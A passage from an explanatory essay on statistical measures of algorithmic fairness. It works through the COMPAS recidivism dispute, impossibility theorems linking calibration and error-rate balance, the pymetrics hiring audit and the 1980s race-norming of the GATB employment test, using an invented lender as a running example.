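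However, Northpointe's claim was only approximately true. Among people labelled low risk, 35% of Black defendants reoffended, compared with 29% of White defendants, a gap too large to be due to chance. The claim did not concern strict calibration, because a score of 7 out of 10 is not a probability.

The cut-off also affects the comparison. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk, Black defendants were three times as likely as White defendants to be falsely rated high risk, instead of about twice as likely.

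Kallus and Zhou think that Northpointe's appeal to equal accuracy missed part of the problem. They trained their own model on the COMPAS data and compared defendants across groups. The model ranked the person who did not reoffend as safer 81% of the time when that person was White and the reoffender was Black, but only 60% of the time when the races were reversed. Within-group AUCs alone, 0.74 for Black and 0.70 for White defendants, might suggest that the model served Black defendants slightly better. A different learning method gave nearly the same results.

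Three years after the article, the economist Barenstein (2019) reported in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that the data both sides had used contained an error. ProPublica correctly dropped people it had followed for less than two years if they hadn't reoffended, but kept 998 who had. Removing these 998 people lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45% to 36%, and lowers the rate among people labelled higher risk to 55% for Black and 49% for White defendants. The false positive rates don't change, because they depend only on people who did not reoffend. The share of reoffenders labelled low risk barely changes, because the 998 had much the same mix of scores as the other reoffenders.

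The error therefore left ProPublica's main finding intact but made Northpointe's look somewhat better than it was, because correcting the error widens the gap in reliability between the groups from 4 to 6 percentage points. The error also shows that a sample with too many people who have the outcome can badly distort calibration and predictive parity while barely changing error rates.

Recounting the data would not show which comparison matters more. Defendants who won't reoffend have good reason to care about the false positive rate, as do judges about what a label predicts. Both comparisons also rely on arrests, which are an imperfect record of crime. If the police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same behavior, equal arrest rates among people with the same score would not mean equal rates of offending.

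### Inequality between groups and within them

A lender can remove a gap between groups while treating people within each group more unequally. *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness* (Speicher, Heidari and colleagues, 2018) measures both kinds of inequality on one scale, using an index that economists developed to measure income inequality.

They first assign each person a benefit b, which compares the decision with what the person deserved, judged by the outcome:

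b = decision − outcome + 1

where approval and repayment each count as 1, and refusal and default as 0. An applicant gets 1 if the decision was right, 2 if the lender approved them and they defaulted, and 0 if it refused them and they would have repaid. The generalized entropy index then measures how unequal these benefits are:

E = 1/(nα(α − 1)) × Σ [(b/μ)^α − 1]

Here n is the number of people, μ is the average benefit, and α is a constant the analyst chooses. With α = 2, the index is half the variance of the benefits divided by the square of their average. It is zero when everyone receives the same benefit.

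The index splits exactly into two parts. The between-group part is the index recalculated with each person's benefit replaced by their group's average. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group.

With a cut-off of 0.5, the invented lender wrongly refuses 10 people in A and approves 10 who default, while in B it wrongly refuses 16 and approves 4 who default. The average benefit is therefore 1.00 in A and 0.88 in B. Suppose the lender tries to close this gap by approving 10 of B's low scorers, chosen by lottery, and 2 of them repay.

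| Rule | Average benefit in A | Average benefit in B | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut-off of 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.0020 | 0.1091 | 0.1111 |
| The same, plus 10 low scorers in B | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.1172 | 0.1173 |

The gap between groups almost disappears, but total inequality rises by about 6%. The lottery corrects two wrongful refusals but adds eight loans that go unpaid. The between-group part was less than 2% of the original total, so removing it could reduce inequality only slightly.

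Speicher and colleagues also prove a general result about the rule with the lowest total inequality at a given level of accuracy. If another rule at that accuracy has less between-group inequality, then minimising between-group inequality alone must produce more within-group inequality and a higher total than the first rule does. This follows almost directly from the definition of a minimum. A group correction could still reduce both kinds of inequality for a lender whose current rule is far from the best one.

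The lottery's result also depends heavily on the values given to the benefits. Counting an unpaid loan as a double benefit is questionable, because defaulting can ruin a borrower's credit. If it counts as 1 instead of 2, the same lottery lowers total inequality from 0.075 to 0.068. Speicher and colleagues accept that other values may suit other situations, so anyone who uses the index should report whether their conclusion holds when the values change.

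The index also depends on how finely the analyst divides the population. Splitting people by both race and sex can only increase the between-group part compared with splitting them by race alone. If each person is a separate group, all inequality is between groups.

### Small groups and pooled jobs

Finer groups contain fewer people, which makes every measure less certain. If a lender approves 20 of 100 applicants from a group, the 95% confidence interval for the group's underlying approval rate runs from about 13% to 29%. If it approves 2 of 10, the interval is 6% to 51%. Error rates are even less certain because they use only part of the group. The lender's true positive rate of 50% in B comes from 32 repayers, so the interval is 34% to 66% even though B has 100 applicants.

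Petersen and colleagues recommend reporting a separate range for each group instead of a single figure for the difference. In their records of more than 400,000 people, they could reliably say that a model predicted depression much better for some groups than for others, with AUCs from 0.6 to 0.75. They excluded groups with fewer than 2,000 people in the test data.

Pooling data narrows these ranges, but it can hide the disparity an auditor is looking for. Bommasani and colleagues studied 4.2 million job applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. All were screened by pymetrics, a company that scores applicants on how they play online games. The company's models recommended 58.3% of White, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was therefore 0.90, above 0.8. The company's own researchers had earlier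 reported similar results.

Bommasani and colleagues got a different result when they tested each position separately. Black applicants faced adverse impact, meaning a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant difference, in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. These positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of positions and 14.7% of applications. If both groups had been recommended for those positions at the same rate as the most selected group, about 40,800 more applications would have gone forward. These disparities occurred even though pymetrics tries to remove them from each model before using it.

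In an interview for *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explains that a model might favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs, yet look balanced on average. Suppose a vendor recommends 60 of 100 Black and 40 of 100 White applicants for a warehouse job, and the reverse for a finance job. Both groups have a pooled rate of 50%, so the impact ratio is 1, but in each job the less favoured group has a ratio of 0.67.

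When hundreds of positions are tested separately, some will look unfair by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues applied a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. Without it, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants would have been 17.6%. The test can also miss real disparities in positions with few applicants. If 18 of 30 White applicants and 12 of 30 Black applicants are recommended for a position, the impact ratio is 0.67, but z is only 1.55, so the position passes. The researchers excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants gave their race, and about 60% of applicants gave none, so they expect their figures to understate the problem.

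The study could not compare error rates or calibration because nobody recorded how well the applicants would have done the jobs. Its figures show that selection rates differed, but not whether the models misjudged anyone.

It did find a pattern among individuals that impact ratios cannot show. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than expected if each decision were independent. Two vendors could have identical impact ratios in every job while one spreads its rejections across many applicants and the other keeps rejecting the same people.

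## Why the measures conflict

The lender's scores are calibrated within groups, but they fail balance, equalized odds and demographic parity. Better data would not fix all of this. Even a lender that predicted every repayment perfectly would fail demographic parity, because the groups repay at different rates.

### Calibration and balance

Kleinberg and colleagues proved in 2016 that a score can be calibrated within groups and also balanced, both among people with the outcome and among people without it, only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly.

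The proof is short enough to carry out on the 200 applicants. Calibration makes a group's scores add up to the number of its members who repay, which is 50 in A and 32 in B. Balance requires defaulters to have the same average score in both groups, say u, and repayers to have the same average, say v. Adding up the scores in each group gives two equations:

A: 50u + 50v = 50

B: 68u + 32v = 32

The first equation gives v = 1 − u. Substituting that into the second gives 36u = 0, so the defaulters' average score u is 0 and the repayers' average score v is 1. Every defaulter must therefore score 0 and every repayer 1. If 50 people in each group had repaid, the two equations would be the same and many pairs of averages would solve them. The lender's actual scores solve each equation with a different pair of averages, 0.32 and 0.68 in A and about 0.235 and 0.50 in B.

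The proof applies whether the scores come from software, a judge or a loan officer, and it still holds if they use group membership or involve a lottery. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

Demographic parity conflicts with calibration, as the lender's unequal averages showed, and also with balance. If the scores are balanced, the average score is 0.5u + 0.5v in group A and 0.68u + 0.32v in group B. These averages differ by 0.18 × (v − u), which is zero only if repayers and defaulters get the same average score, and then the scores would be useless for telling them apart.

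*The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) derives all these conflicts from one equation and makes the more general claim that passing a finite list of fairness tests never certifies a model as fair. Each test compares the average of some quantity in the two groups, and any finite number of averages can match while the groups differ in some other way. For example, adding 0.18 to every score in B equalised the averages but not the distributions. Adding well-chosen tests shrinks the worst remaining difference but never eliminates it. The general claim holds even when base rates are equal. However, its definition of potential unfairness includes every remaining difference between the groups' data, which is much broader than what most people mean by the term.

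### After the cut-off

The conflict remains when the lender turns scores into decisions. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives a formula that connects the relevant rates within any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the base rate, FPR and TPR are the false and true positive rates, and PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of approved applicants who repay.

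The formula counts approvals. When the predictive value is 80%, meaning that 80% of approved applicants repay, the lender approves one defaulter for every four repayers. In A it approves 40 repayers and 10 defaulters, who are 20% of A's 50 defaulters. In B it approves 16 repayers and 4 defaulters, who are 6% of B's 68. Suppose the lender could identify enough good borrowers in B to raise the true positive rate there to 80%, as in A, with the same predictive value. B's false positive rate would rise only to 9.4%, still less than half of A's. If two groups have different base rates and the same predictive value, at least one of their error rates must differ, unless the predictions are perfect.

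Chouldechova used the formula to explain the figures in the COMPAS dispute. The odds of reoffending, p/(1 − p), were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for White defendants. Even if a "higher risk" label had been equally reliable for both groups and had been given to the same share of reoffenders in each, the false positive rate would have been 1.63 times as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9. The difference in recorded base rates therefore explains most of ProPublica's main finding, but it doesn't show why the base rates differed or whether the arrest records behind them were fair.

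### Similar treatment and equal approval rates

Individual fairness can also conflict with demographic parity. Dwork and colleagues proved that if a rule treats similar people similarly, the approval rates of two groups can differ by at most the Wasserstein distance between the groups, calculated with the same measure of similarity. Such a rule therefore guarantees roughly equal approval rates only when the groups have roughly the same mix of relevant characteristics.

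When distance is the difference in scores, the lender's approval rates for A and B can differ by at most 0.18. Let h be the chance of approval for a high scorer and l the chance for a low scorer. The approval rate is 0.5h + 0.5l in A and 0.2h + 0.8l in B, so the gap is 0.3 × (h − l). The two scores are 0.6 apart, so h − l can be at most 0.6, which makes the largest possible gap 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The lottery described earlier, which gives low scorers a 40% chance of approval, reaches this limit, approving 70% of A and 52% of B.

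The lender can close the gap only by giving high and low scorers the same chance of a loan, which wastes the information in its files, or by giving people with the same score different chances depending on their group.

### An accounting identity

The impossibility theorems say that some unfairness must remain but not how much. Elzayn and Goldin answer this for scores that are calibrated in the population as a whole, whether or not they are calibrated within groups. For such scores,

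miscalibration + imbalance = Brier score × difference in group share

The difference in group share is group A's share of the people with the outcome minus its share of the people without it. Group A has 50 of the 82 repayers (61.0%) and 50 of the 118 defaulters (42.4%), so the difference is 0.186. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget".

The derivation uses covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let g be 1 for people in A and 0 for people in B. The covariance of g with any other quantity is then

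A's share × B's share × (average of the quantity in A − average in B)

Imbalance, I, is the covariance of score s and group g among people with the same outcome y, averaged over everyone. Miscalibration, M, is the covariance of y and g among people with the same score, averaged in the same way. Both are weighted gaps between the groups, with the most weight where there are many people and both groups are well represented.

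Statisticians have a standard rule for splitting a covariance: the total equals the average covariance inside subsets of the population plus the covariance of the subsets' averages. Dividing people by score gives

cov(y, g) = M + cov(average y at each score, average g at each score)

Because the scores are calibrated overall, the average y at each score is the score itself, and the last term is simply cov(s, g). Dividing people by outcome instead gives

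cov(s, g) = I + cov(average s for each outcome, average g for each outcome)

Substituting the second equation into the first leaves

M + I = cov(y, g) − cov(average s for each outcome, average g for each outcome)

There are only two outcomes, so both covariances on the right take a simple form. Let V be the variance of outcomes, D the difference in group share, and m₁ and m₀ the average scores of everyone with and without the outcome. Then cov(y, g) = V × D, the other covariance is V × D × (m₁ − m₀), and

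M + I = V × D × (1 − (m₁ − m₀))

For calibrated scores, m₁ − m₀ equals the variance of the scores divided by V, so V × (1 − (m₁ − m₀)) equals V minus the variance of the scores. This is the Brier score of a calibrated model. Therefore, M + I = Brier score × D.

The lender's scores are calibrated within groups, so M is zero and the imbalance terms alone must equal the right-hand side. Repayers make up 41% of applicants, and their scores average 0.68 in A and 0.50 in B. They contribute 0.41 × 0.610 × 0.390 × 0.18 = 0.0176. Defaulters make up 59%, and their scores average 0.32 in A and 0.235 in B. They contribute 0.59 × 0.424 × 0.576 × 0.085 = 0.0122. The two contributions sum to 0.0298, which equals the right-hand side, 0.16 × 0.186.

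Other scores for the same 200 people have different budgets:

| Scores | Brier score | Budget | Imbalance | Miscalibration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.1600 | 0.0298 | 0.0298 | 0 |
| Job records added for low scorers in B | 0.1560 | 0.0290 | 0.0290 | 0 |
| Everyone given their group's base rate | 0.2338 | 0.0435 | 0.0435 | 0 |
| Everyone given 0.41 | 0.2419 | 0.0450 | 0 | 0.0450 |

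Giving everyone a score of 0.41 removes imbalance completely, but that score is too low for A and too high for B. This constant score has the largest budget because it is the least accurate.

For yes-or-no outcomes, a more accurate score always leaves less total unfairness to distribute, so Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements. But parts of that total can still grow. The job records, which split B's low scorers into people with scores of 0.3 and 0.1, cut the gap among repayers from 0.18 to 0.155 but widen the gap among defaulters from 0.085 to 0.096. Demographic parity isn't part of the total, and even perfect predictions would leave average scores of 0.50 and 0.32.

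### Tests on COMPAS and the limits of the identity

Elzayn and Goldin trained four kinds of model on the COMPAS data, starting with one piece of information about each defendant and adding more. As predictions improved, the measured total of miscalibration and imbalance fell by close to the amount the formula gives. The formula is an algebraic identity, so this mainly confirms that researchers can estimate its terms from a sample of ordinary size.

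Their second experiment, which is more informative, applied correction methods from two widely used software packages, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. Methods that reduced either miscalibration or imbalance tended to increase the other, and because they also tended to make predictions worse, the sum of the two usually grew. Penalising imbalance more heavily during training also lowered imbalance and raised miscalibration. When they penalised only the imbalance among reoffenders in the COMPAS data, the imbalance among the other defendants reversed direction. They found similar trade-offs in data on incomes, German loans and bank marketing, although in those datasets imbalance sometimes fell in both outcome classes at once.

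An important weakness of the identity is that its terms have signs, so unfairness in opposite directions cancels out. Take the earlier case in which 45 of A's 50 high scorers and 11 of B's 20 repay, but suppose that 5 of A's 50 low scorers and 21 of B's 80 repay. The base rates, the scores and the Brier score are as before. But A's repayment rate is 35 percentage points higher than B's among people who score 0.8, and 16 points lower among people who score 0.2. Lenders would have good reason to treat the groups differently at both scores, yet M is exactly zero. In effect, M measures only whether the gap between the groups' average scores matches the gap between their base rates. A regulator concerned about particular scores would need to check each one separately.

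The identity also fails for scores that aren't calibrated in the whole population. Adding 0.18 to every score in B, for example, makes the left-hand side −0.014 and the right-hand side 0.033. The identity also covers only two groups, divided by a single characteristic.

For outcomes with more than two possible values, such as the share of a loan that a borrower pays back, accuracy limits the total only loosely, and a more accurate score can have a larger total. The total's absolute value can be no larger than the standard deviation of A's share across outcome levels times the square root of the Brier score (the average squared error).

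The impossibility theorem can fail here. Elzayn and Goldin construct a case that fits loans well. Suppose the share of a loan that borrowers repay is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the lender's files show only whether a person will repay more than half. The lender gives a score of 0.75 to those who will and 0.25 to those who won't. Group A makes up 90% of the upper half and 10% of the lower half, but within each half the two groups repay alike. The score is then calibrated within groups, because people with the same score repay the same average share in both groups. It is also balanced, because people who repay the same share get the same score, even though the score is far from perfect and the groups' average repayments are 0.70 and 0.30.

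Avoiding the impossibility depends on the jump in scores at the halfway point, where someone who repays 51% scores 0.5 higher than someone who repays 49%. The impossibility returns if average scores never differ by more than the outcomes do and a group's share of the population steadily rises or falls with the outcome.

### Settling for nearly equal

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality and would often accept a difference of a few percentage points. They start with false positive rates, false negative rates and overall accuracy. If each may differ between groups by up to γ, and the base rates differ by ε, the share of all possible pairs of error rates that can meet the requirement is

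4γ/ε − 4γ²/ε²

The lender's base rates are 18 points apart, so with a tolerance of 5 points this comes to 80%. That figure is less encouraging than it sounds, because it includes error rates no lender would accept, such as those of a coin toss.

Using predictive value instead of accuracy is closer to the original theorems, but it doesn't give such a simple formula, so Bell and colleagues had a computer count the solutions in steps of one percentage point. Across all pairs of base rates, it found 3,640 solutions when they allowed no difference between groups and 199,314 when they allowed differences of up to 10 percentage points.

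They then checked, for 16 prediction tasks in five real datasets, whether any set of people of a given size nearly equalised both error rates and predictive value without lowering overall predictive value. In predicting employment for men and women, with base rates of 49% and 44%, such a set existed at every size. In predicting diabetes risk, with base rates of 45% for men and 90% for women, one existed only when selecting 5% to 10% of people. For a German exam in Ukraine, with base rates of 27% among rural and 9% among urban students, no such set existed at any size.

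The search for these selections could use the recorded outcomes, which a lender doesn't have when it decides. Whether a real model could find such a selection depends on how much information it has about each person.

The invented lender can in fact get within 5 points on all three measures, but at a high price. It approves 30 of A's 50 high scorers by lottery, all 20 high scorers in B and one of B's low scorers. The expected results are:

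| Measure | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repayers approved | 48.0% | 50.6% |
| Defaulters approved | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| Approved applicants who repay | 80.0% | 77.1% |

The lender now makes 51 loans instead of 70, and about 40 people repay instead of 56. Most of the improvement comes from refusing good applicants in A. Bell and colleagues also found that near-equality is easier to reach when there are fewer places to fill. The lender's result shows why feasibility alone isn't a reason to choose such a rule.

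### Changing the base rates

The theorems take base rates as given. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, consider cases where people decide how to behave partly because of how they expect to be classified, as taxpayers do when they know about audits. In their model, complying with a rule costs each person something, and a favourable decision is worth r. Someone complies if

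cost ≤ r × (TPR − FPR)

The difference in brackets is how much complying raises the person's chance of a favourable decision. An institution that can change r, for example by adjusting a fine or a benefit, can therefore change a group's base rate.

Penn and Patty prove that some combination of decision rule and stakes always produces equal error rates and equal predictive value. The institution first equalises the error rates, using lotteries where necessary. It then adjusts the stakes, r, in each group until both groups comply equally often. The base rates then match, so Chouldechova's formula no longer rules out equal predictive value.

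The drawback is that the same decision may have different consequences in each group. In one example, the cost of complying averages 0 in group X and 1 in group Y, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. Without incentives, 50% of X and 16% of Y comply. Raising compliance in Y to 50% without changing it in X requires a reward that only Y receives. When the whole distribution of costs is higher for one group, as it is here, no common reward will work.

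In other cases, equal stakes can equalise compliance across the groups. If costs in X average 0 but vary twice as widely as in Y, a large enough reward offered to everyone raises compliance to 84% in both groups. But if average costs in Y are −1 instead of 1, so that most of its members would comply without a reward, equal stakes equalise the groups only by penalising compliance until it falls to 16% in both, which would satisfy the statistical measures but defeat the purpose of the rule.

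These results are theoretical and apply only where behaviour can still change, so Penn and Patty exclude past crimes and medical diagnoses. Loan repayment fits better because borrowers can respond to the terms they are offered, but a lender would need to know a lot about how each group responds.

### Does fairness require all of the measures?

The conflict is a moral dilemma only if fairness requires each of the conflicting measures. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that fairness requires at most one of the eleven measures he considers, calibration within groups.

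His argument rests on an imaginary game. Everyone receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and then goes to one of two rooms at random. An algorithm has to predict whose coin will land heads. It uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. No one could do better, and no one suffers because of the room they are in. Hedden supposes that the coins land exactly as often as their labels say:

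| | Room 1 | Room 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Coins that land heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Average score when the coin lands heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score when it lands tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Heads predictions that are correct | 75% | 60% |

The scores are calibrated in both rooms but fail the other ten measures, even though the base rates are equal. They fail because the coins in Room 2 have chances of heads closer to 50% and so are harder to predict. In the accounting identity, the budget is zero and the two imbalances, 0.1675 and −0.1675, cancel out. If the algorithm is fair, none of the ten measures is necessary for fairness.

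Hedden acknowledges that race differs from rooms, which don't affect anyone's coin. Race has a history of oppression and affects what appears in people's records. He accepts that failing one of the ten measures can be evidence of unfairness. He also limits his argument to predictions. A fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision, and the best remedy may be to change the cut-offs or the wider society rather than the score.

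Hedden's argument is hard to fault as a claim about strict necessity, since one counterexample is enough, but it is less useful to a lender. The labels in the game contain everything there is to know about the coins, whereas a lender chooses what to record. If its files contain less information about people in B, more of B's good borrowers will look like bad ones, and the scores can still be calibrated. Unequal error rates might be the only visible sign of the problem. A reply to Hedden summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute accepts that the measures aren't necessary for every system but holds that his argument doesn't apply to most automated decision systems in use today. The measures may therefore be necessary for some of the most common systems.

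Others doubt that calibration deserves its special place. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that in ordinary hiring, with no algorithm involved, people don't consider a lack of calibration unfair bias. Hedden himself acknowledges that calibration can require scoring people by their group. If the coins had no labels, but everyone in one room had a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in the other had one with a 30% chance, only a score based on the room would be calibrated within groups. In that case, he would rather base the score on the room than give up calibration.

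Hu's objection is that each person belongs to many groups. Hu thinks this is a problem not just for calibration but for any group statistic when someone uses it to judge whether an individual was treated fairly. If Hu is right, the objection weakens the case for calibration without strengthening the case for equal error rates.

Fairness might require only a condition slightly weaker than calibration. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose one called spanning, which every calibrated score meets. Unlike calibration, spanning is compatible with equalized odds outside trivial cases. Whether spanning protects people as well as calibration does is a further moral question.

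### Hellman's case for error rates

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends error rates as a measure of fairness in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that calibration concerns what a decision-maker should believe about a person, whereas error rates concern how to treat people, and that fairness is mainly about treatment. She prefers to compare the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate across groups. If the ratio differs, the decision-maker may be weighing the two kinds of mistake differently for each group. Hedden notes that Hellman regards an unequal ratio as potential evidence of unfairness, not proof.

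With medium and high COMPAS scores counted as higher risk, the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate was 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.49 for White defendants. Black defendants who didn't reoffend were therefore more likely to be misclassified than those who did, while the reverse was true for White defendants.

However, an unequal ratio doesn't show that anyone weighed the mistakes differently. In Hedden's game the ratio is 3 in one room and 1 in the other, although the algorithm applies the same rule to everyone. The invented lender also uses a single cut-off, which weighs each kind of mistake the same way in both groups, and its ratios are 1 in A and 0.12 in B. The lender's ratios differ because far more of B's applicants have low scores.

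Hellman's argument is more convincing as a point about who bears the cost of mistakes. Chouldechova calculates this for a simple sentencing policy in which people labelled high risk receive the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. The average difference in penalty between two groups of people who won't reoffend is

(maximum − minimum) × difference in false positive rates

If the "higher risk" label added a year to a sentence, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two and a half months longer on average than White defendants who would not have reoffended. This would be a serious harm even if the label were equally reliable for both groups. If the label led to extra support instead, the same error rates would matter for a different reason, because reoffenders who were not labeled higher risk would miss out on that support.

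### Binns and the choice of similarity

Binns claims that individual and group fairness don't conflict in principle, but his claim concerns a different pair of measures. He argues that both can express the same commitment to equality, and that they seem to clash when people apply them without asking what caused a gap between groups.

Changing the measure of similarity, as Binns did with SAT scores, can remove the conflict between individual fairness and demographic parity. Suppose a panel decides that 30 of B's 80 low scorers have weak records only because of past discrimination, and that a lender should treat them as similar to people who score 0.8. Under the new measure, half of each group counts as strong and half as weak. The distance between the groups falls from 0.18 to zero, so the result of Dwork and colleagues implies that any rule that treats similar people alike also approves both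 groups at the same rate.

The conflict with calibration remains, though, because the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues doesn't involve a measure of similarity. If those 30 applicants repay 20% of the time, a score of 0.8 is wrong for them whatever the reasons for their records, and approving them all would lead to about 24 unpaid loans. Binns's argument can justify a lender, or a government that compensates lenders, in accepting that cost, but the cost remains, and the applicants who default may bear part of it.

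## Rescaling scores within each group

In 1981 the US Employment Service, which helps state job offices match applicants with employers, began to compare each applicant only with members of the same racial or ethnic group. Its main test, the General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB), covers cognitive, perceptual and manual abilities. The psychologist Linda Gottfredson (1994) reports in *The Science and Politics of Race-Norming* that Black applicants scored on average about one standard deviation below White applicants, and Hispanic applicants about half a standard deviation below. If offices had referred only the highest scorers to employers, they would have referred few Black or Hispanic applicants. The service instead converted each raw score into a percentile among Black, Hispanic or "other" test-takers (mostly White and Asian), and offices referred people in order of percentile.

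By 1991, agencies in more than 30 states scored the test this way, according to *Adjusted Federal Employment Tests Stir Controversy* (Los Angeles Times, 1991). A raw score of 300 put a Black applicant at the 83rd percentile, a Latino applicant at the 67th and a White applicant at the 45th. The service did not tell employers how it had compiled the figures.

The Justice Department objected in 1986 that the practice was reverse discrimination, and the Labor Department asked the National Academy of Sciences to study it. A committee of the National Research Council, the academy's research arm, reported in 1989. One chapter of the report, *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting*, gives the example of a Black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a White applicant with a raw score of 327. The service would report both scores as 70.

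### The carpenters

The committee illustrated the problem with a study of 136 working carpenters. The carpenters took the test, their supervisors rated them, and the committee divided both the scores and the ratings into high and low.

| Measure | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failed the test, among good workers | 11 of 71 (15%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Passed the test, among poor workers | 9 of 20 (45%) | 5 of 29 (17%) |
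| Good workers, among those who failed | 11 of 22 (50%) | 8 of 32 (25%) |
| Poor workers, among those who passed | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

The first two rows compare people who do the job equally well, and make the test look unfair to Black carpenters. Half of the good Black carpenters would have lost their chance of a referral, compared with 15% of the good White ones. The last two rows compare people with the same test result, and make the test look unfair to White carpenters, because White carpenters who failed were twice as likely to be good at the job as Black carpenters who failed.

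The same dispute arose 27 years later over COMPAS. ProPublica emphasised error rates, shown in the first two rows, while Northpointe defended COMPAS on the basis of what a result predicts, shown in the last two. The committee knew that these two kinds of fairness conflict. It chose fairness in error rates, arguing that the test's errors should not fall more heavily on groups already disadvantaged by discrimination.

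### Two sizes of adjustment

In the simplest case, within-group scoring adds the same amount to every minority score. The committee considered two amounts:

within-group adjustment = m

performance-based adjustment = (1 − r²) × m

Here m is the gap between the groups' average test scores, and r is the correlation between test score and job performance. Adding m gives both groups the same average score, which achieves demographic parity if the scores are spread the same way in both groups. The second adjustment gives people who perform equally well the same average score, regardless of group, which is close to balance.

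The factor (1 − r²) follows if test scores and performance both have a standard deviation of 1 within each group, and a given test score predicts the same performance in either group. A gap of m in average test scores then goes with a gap of only r × m in average performance. If a minority worker and a majority worker perform equally well, the minority worker's performance is therefore higher relative to their own group's average, by r × m. Within each group, each additional unit of performance goes with r more units of expected test score, so this difference offsets r²m of the gap in the two workers' expected test scores and leaves (1 − r²)m.

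The two adjustments are almost the same for a weak test. With a correlation of 0.3, the committee's average estimate for the GATB, the performance-based adjustment is 91% of m. It would be zero for a perfect test.

### What the adjustments cost

The committee then calculated what would happen if an office referred the top 20% of majority applicants and applied the same cut-off to minority applicants. It assumed that 30% of applicants came from the minority group, that their average score was 0.9 standard deviations lower than the majority's, and that scores had a correlation of 0.2 with performance within each group. In a second scenario, the test predicted performance less well for minority applicants, and they performed somewhat worse than majority applicants with the same score.

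| Ranking by | Correlation with performance | Minority applicants referred | Correlation, second scenario | Minority applicants referred, second scenario |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raw score | 0.22 | 4% | 0.23 | 3% |
| Within-group score | 0.20 | 20% | 0.18 | 18% |
| Performance-based score | 0.20 | 19% | 0.19 | 16% |

In the first scenario, within-group scoring multiplies minority referrals by five and lowers the correlation by about a tenth. The correlation falls because the adjustment removes the difference between the groups' raw scores, which contains a little information about performance.

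The loss can also be measured in job performance. Under the first scenario's assumptions, if an office refers the top fifth of all applicants by raw score, those workers perform about 0.30 standard deviations better than workers picked at random. If it ranks applicants by within-group score instead, the advantage is about 0.28. The committee called the effect of raw scores on minority applicants out of all proportion to the gain. But it warned that the loss matters more when an employer has 10 or 20 candidates for each opening than when it has three.

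The committee also considered referring applicants at random from everyone above a minimum score. This method does not use race, but it reduced the correlation much more and still referred minority applicants at a far lower rate.

The second scenario relies on evidence from another chapter, the National Academies' *Differential Validity and Differential Prediction*. In 72 studies that each included at least 50 Black and 50 non-minority workers, the average correlation between test and performance was 0.12 for Black workers and 0.19 for non-minority workers. In a quarter of the studies, the correlation for Black workers was 0.03 or less, so the test was almost useless for predicting their performance. A single prediction formula for everyone tended to overestimate Black workers' performance slightly, typically by 0.13 standard deviations for those with average scores.

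Nearly all of these studies measured performance by supervisors' ratings, and supervisors tend to rate workers of their own race higher. If White supervisors underrated Black workers, the second scenario is too pessimistic about the adjustments. But the chapter cites a review of 53 studies in which racial differences were about as large on objective measures as in ratings. The committee was reluctant to put much weight on the second scenario, but the evidence doesn't rule it out.

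### What the reported number meant

Rescaled scores can mislead the people who read them. An employer who saw two applicants from different groups with a 70 could easily and wrongly assume that they had done equally well on the test or would do the job equally well. The committee also called it deceptive to give applicants their percentiles without explaining that each group had its own scale.

It proposed reporting both the applicant's percentile within their group, with the group named, and their chance of performing above average in the job. The second figure shows how little a weak test helps predict performance. If test scores have a correlation of 0.3 with job performance, someone at the 16th percentile of all applicants has a 38% chance of performing above average, compared with 62% for someone at the 84th percentile.

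The size of the adjustment was also doubtful, because using the wrong comparison group can make it too large. The service calculated m from samples of people already in work, and it pooled different jobs. In one example, the gap between the groups' averages is 6 points in each of two jobs but 7 points when the jobs are pooled, because more of the minority workers are in the lower-scoring job. When the committee applied the service's within-group scoring to the 72 groups of workers and accepted half of the majority workers in each, the typical acceptance rate for minority workers was 55%.

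As an alternative, the committee suggested that offices refer everyone who would qualify under either ranking. In its example, an employer with two openings asks for four candidates and receives six. No majority applicant loses a referral, but the employer still has only two jobs to fill, so the competition just moves from referral to hiring.

### Gottfredson's criticism

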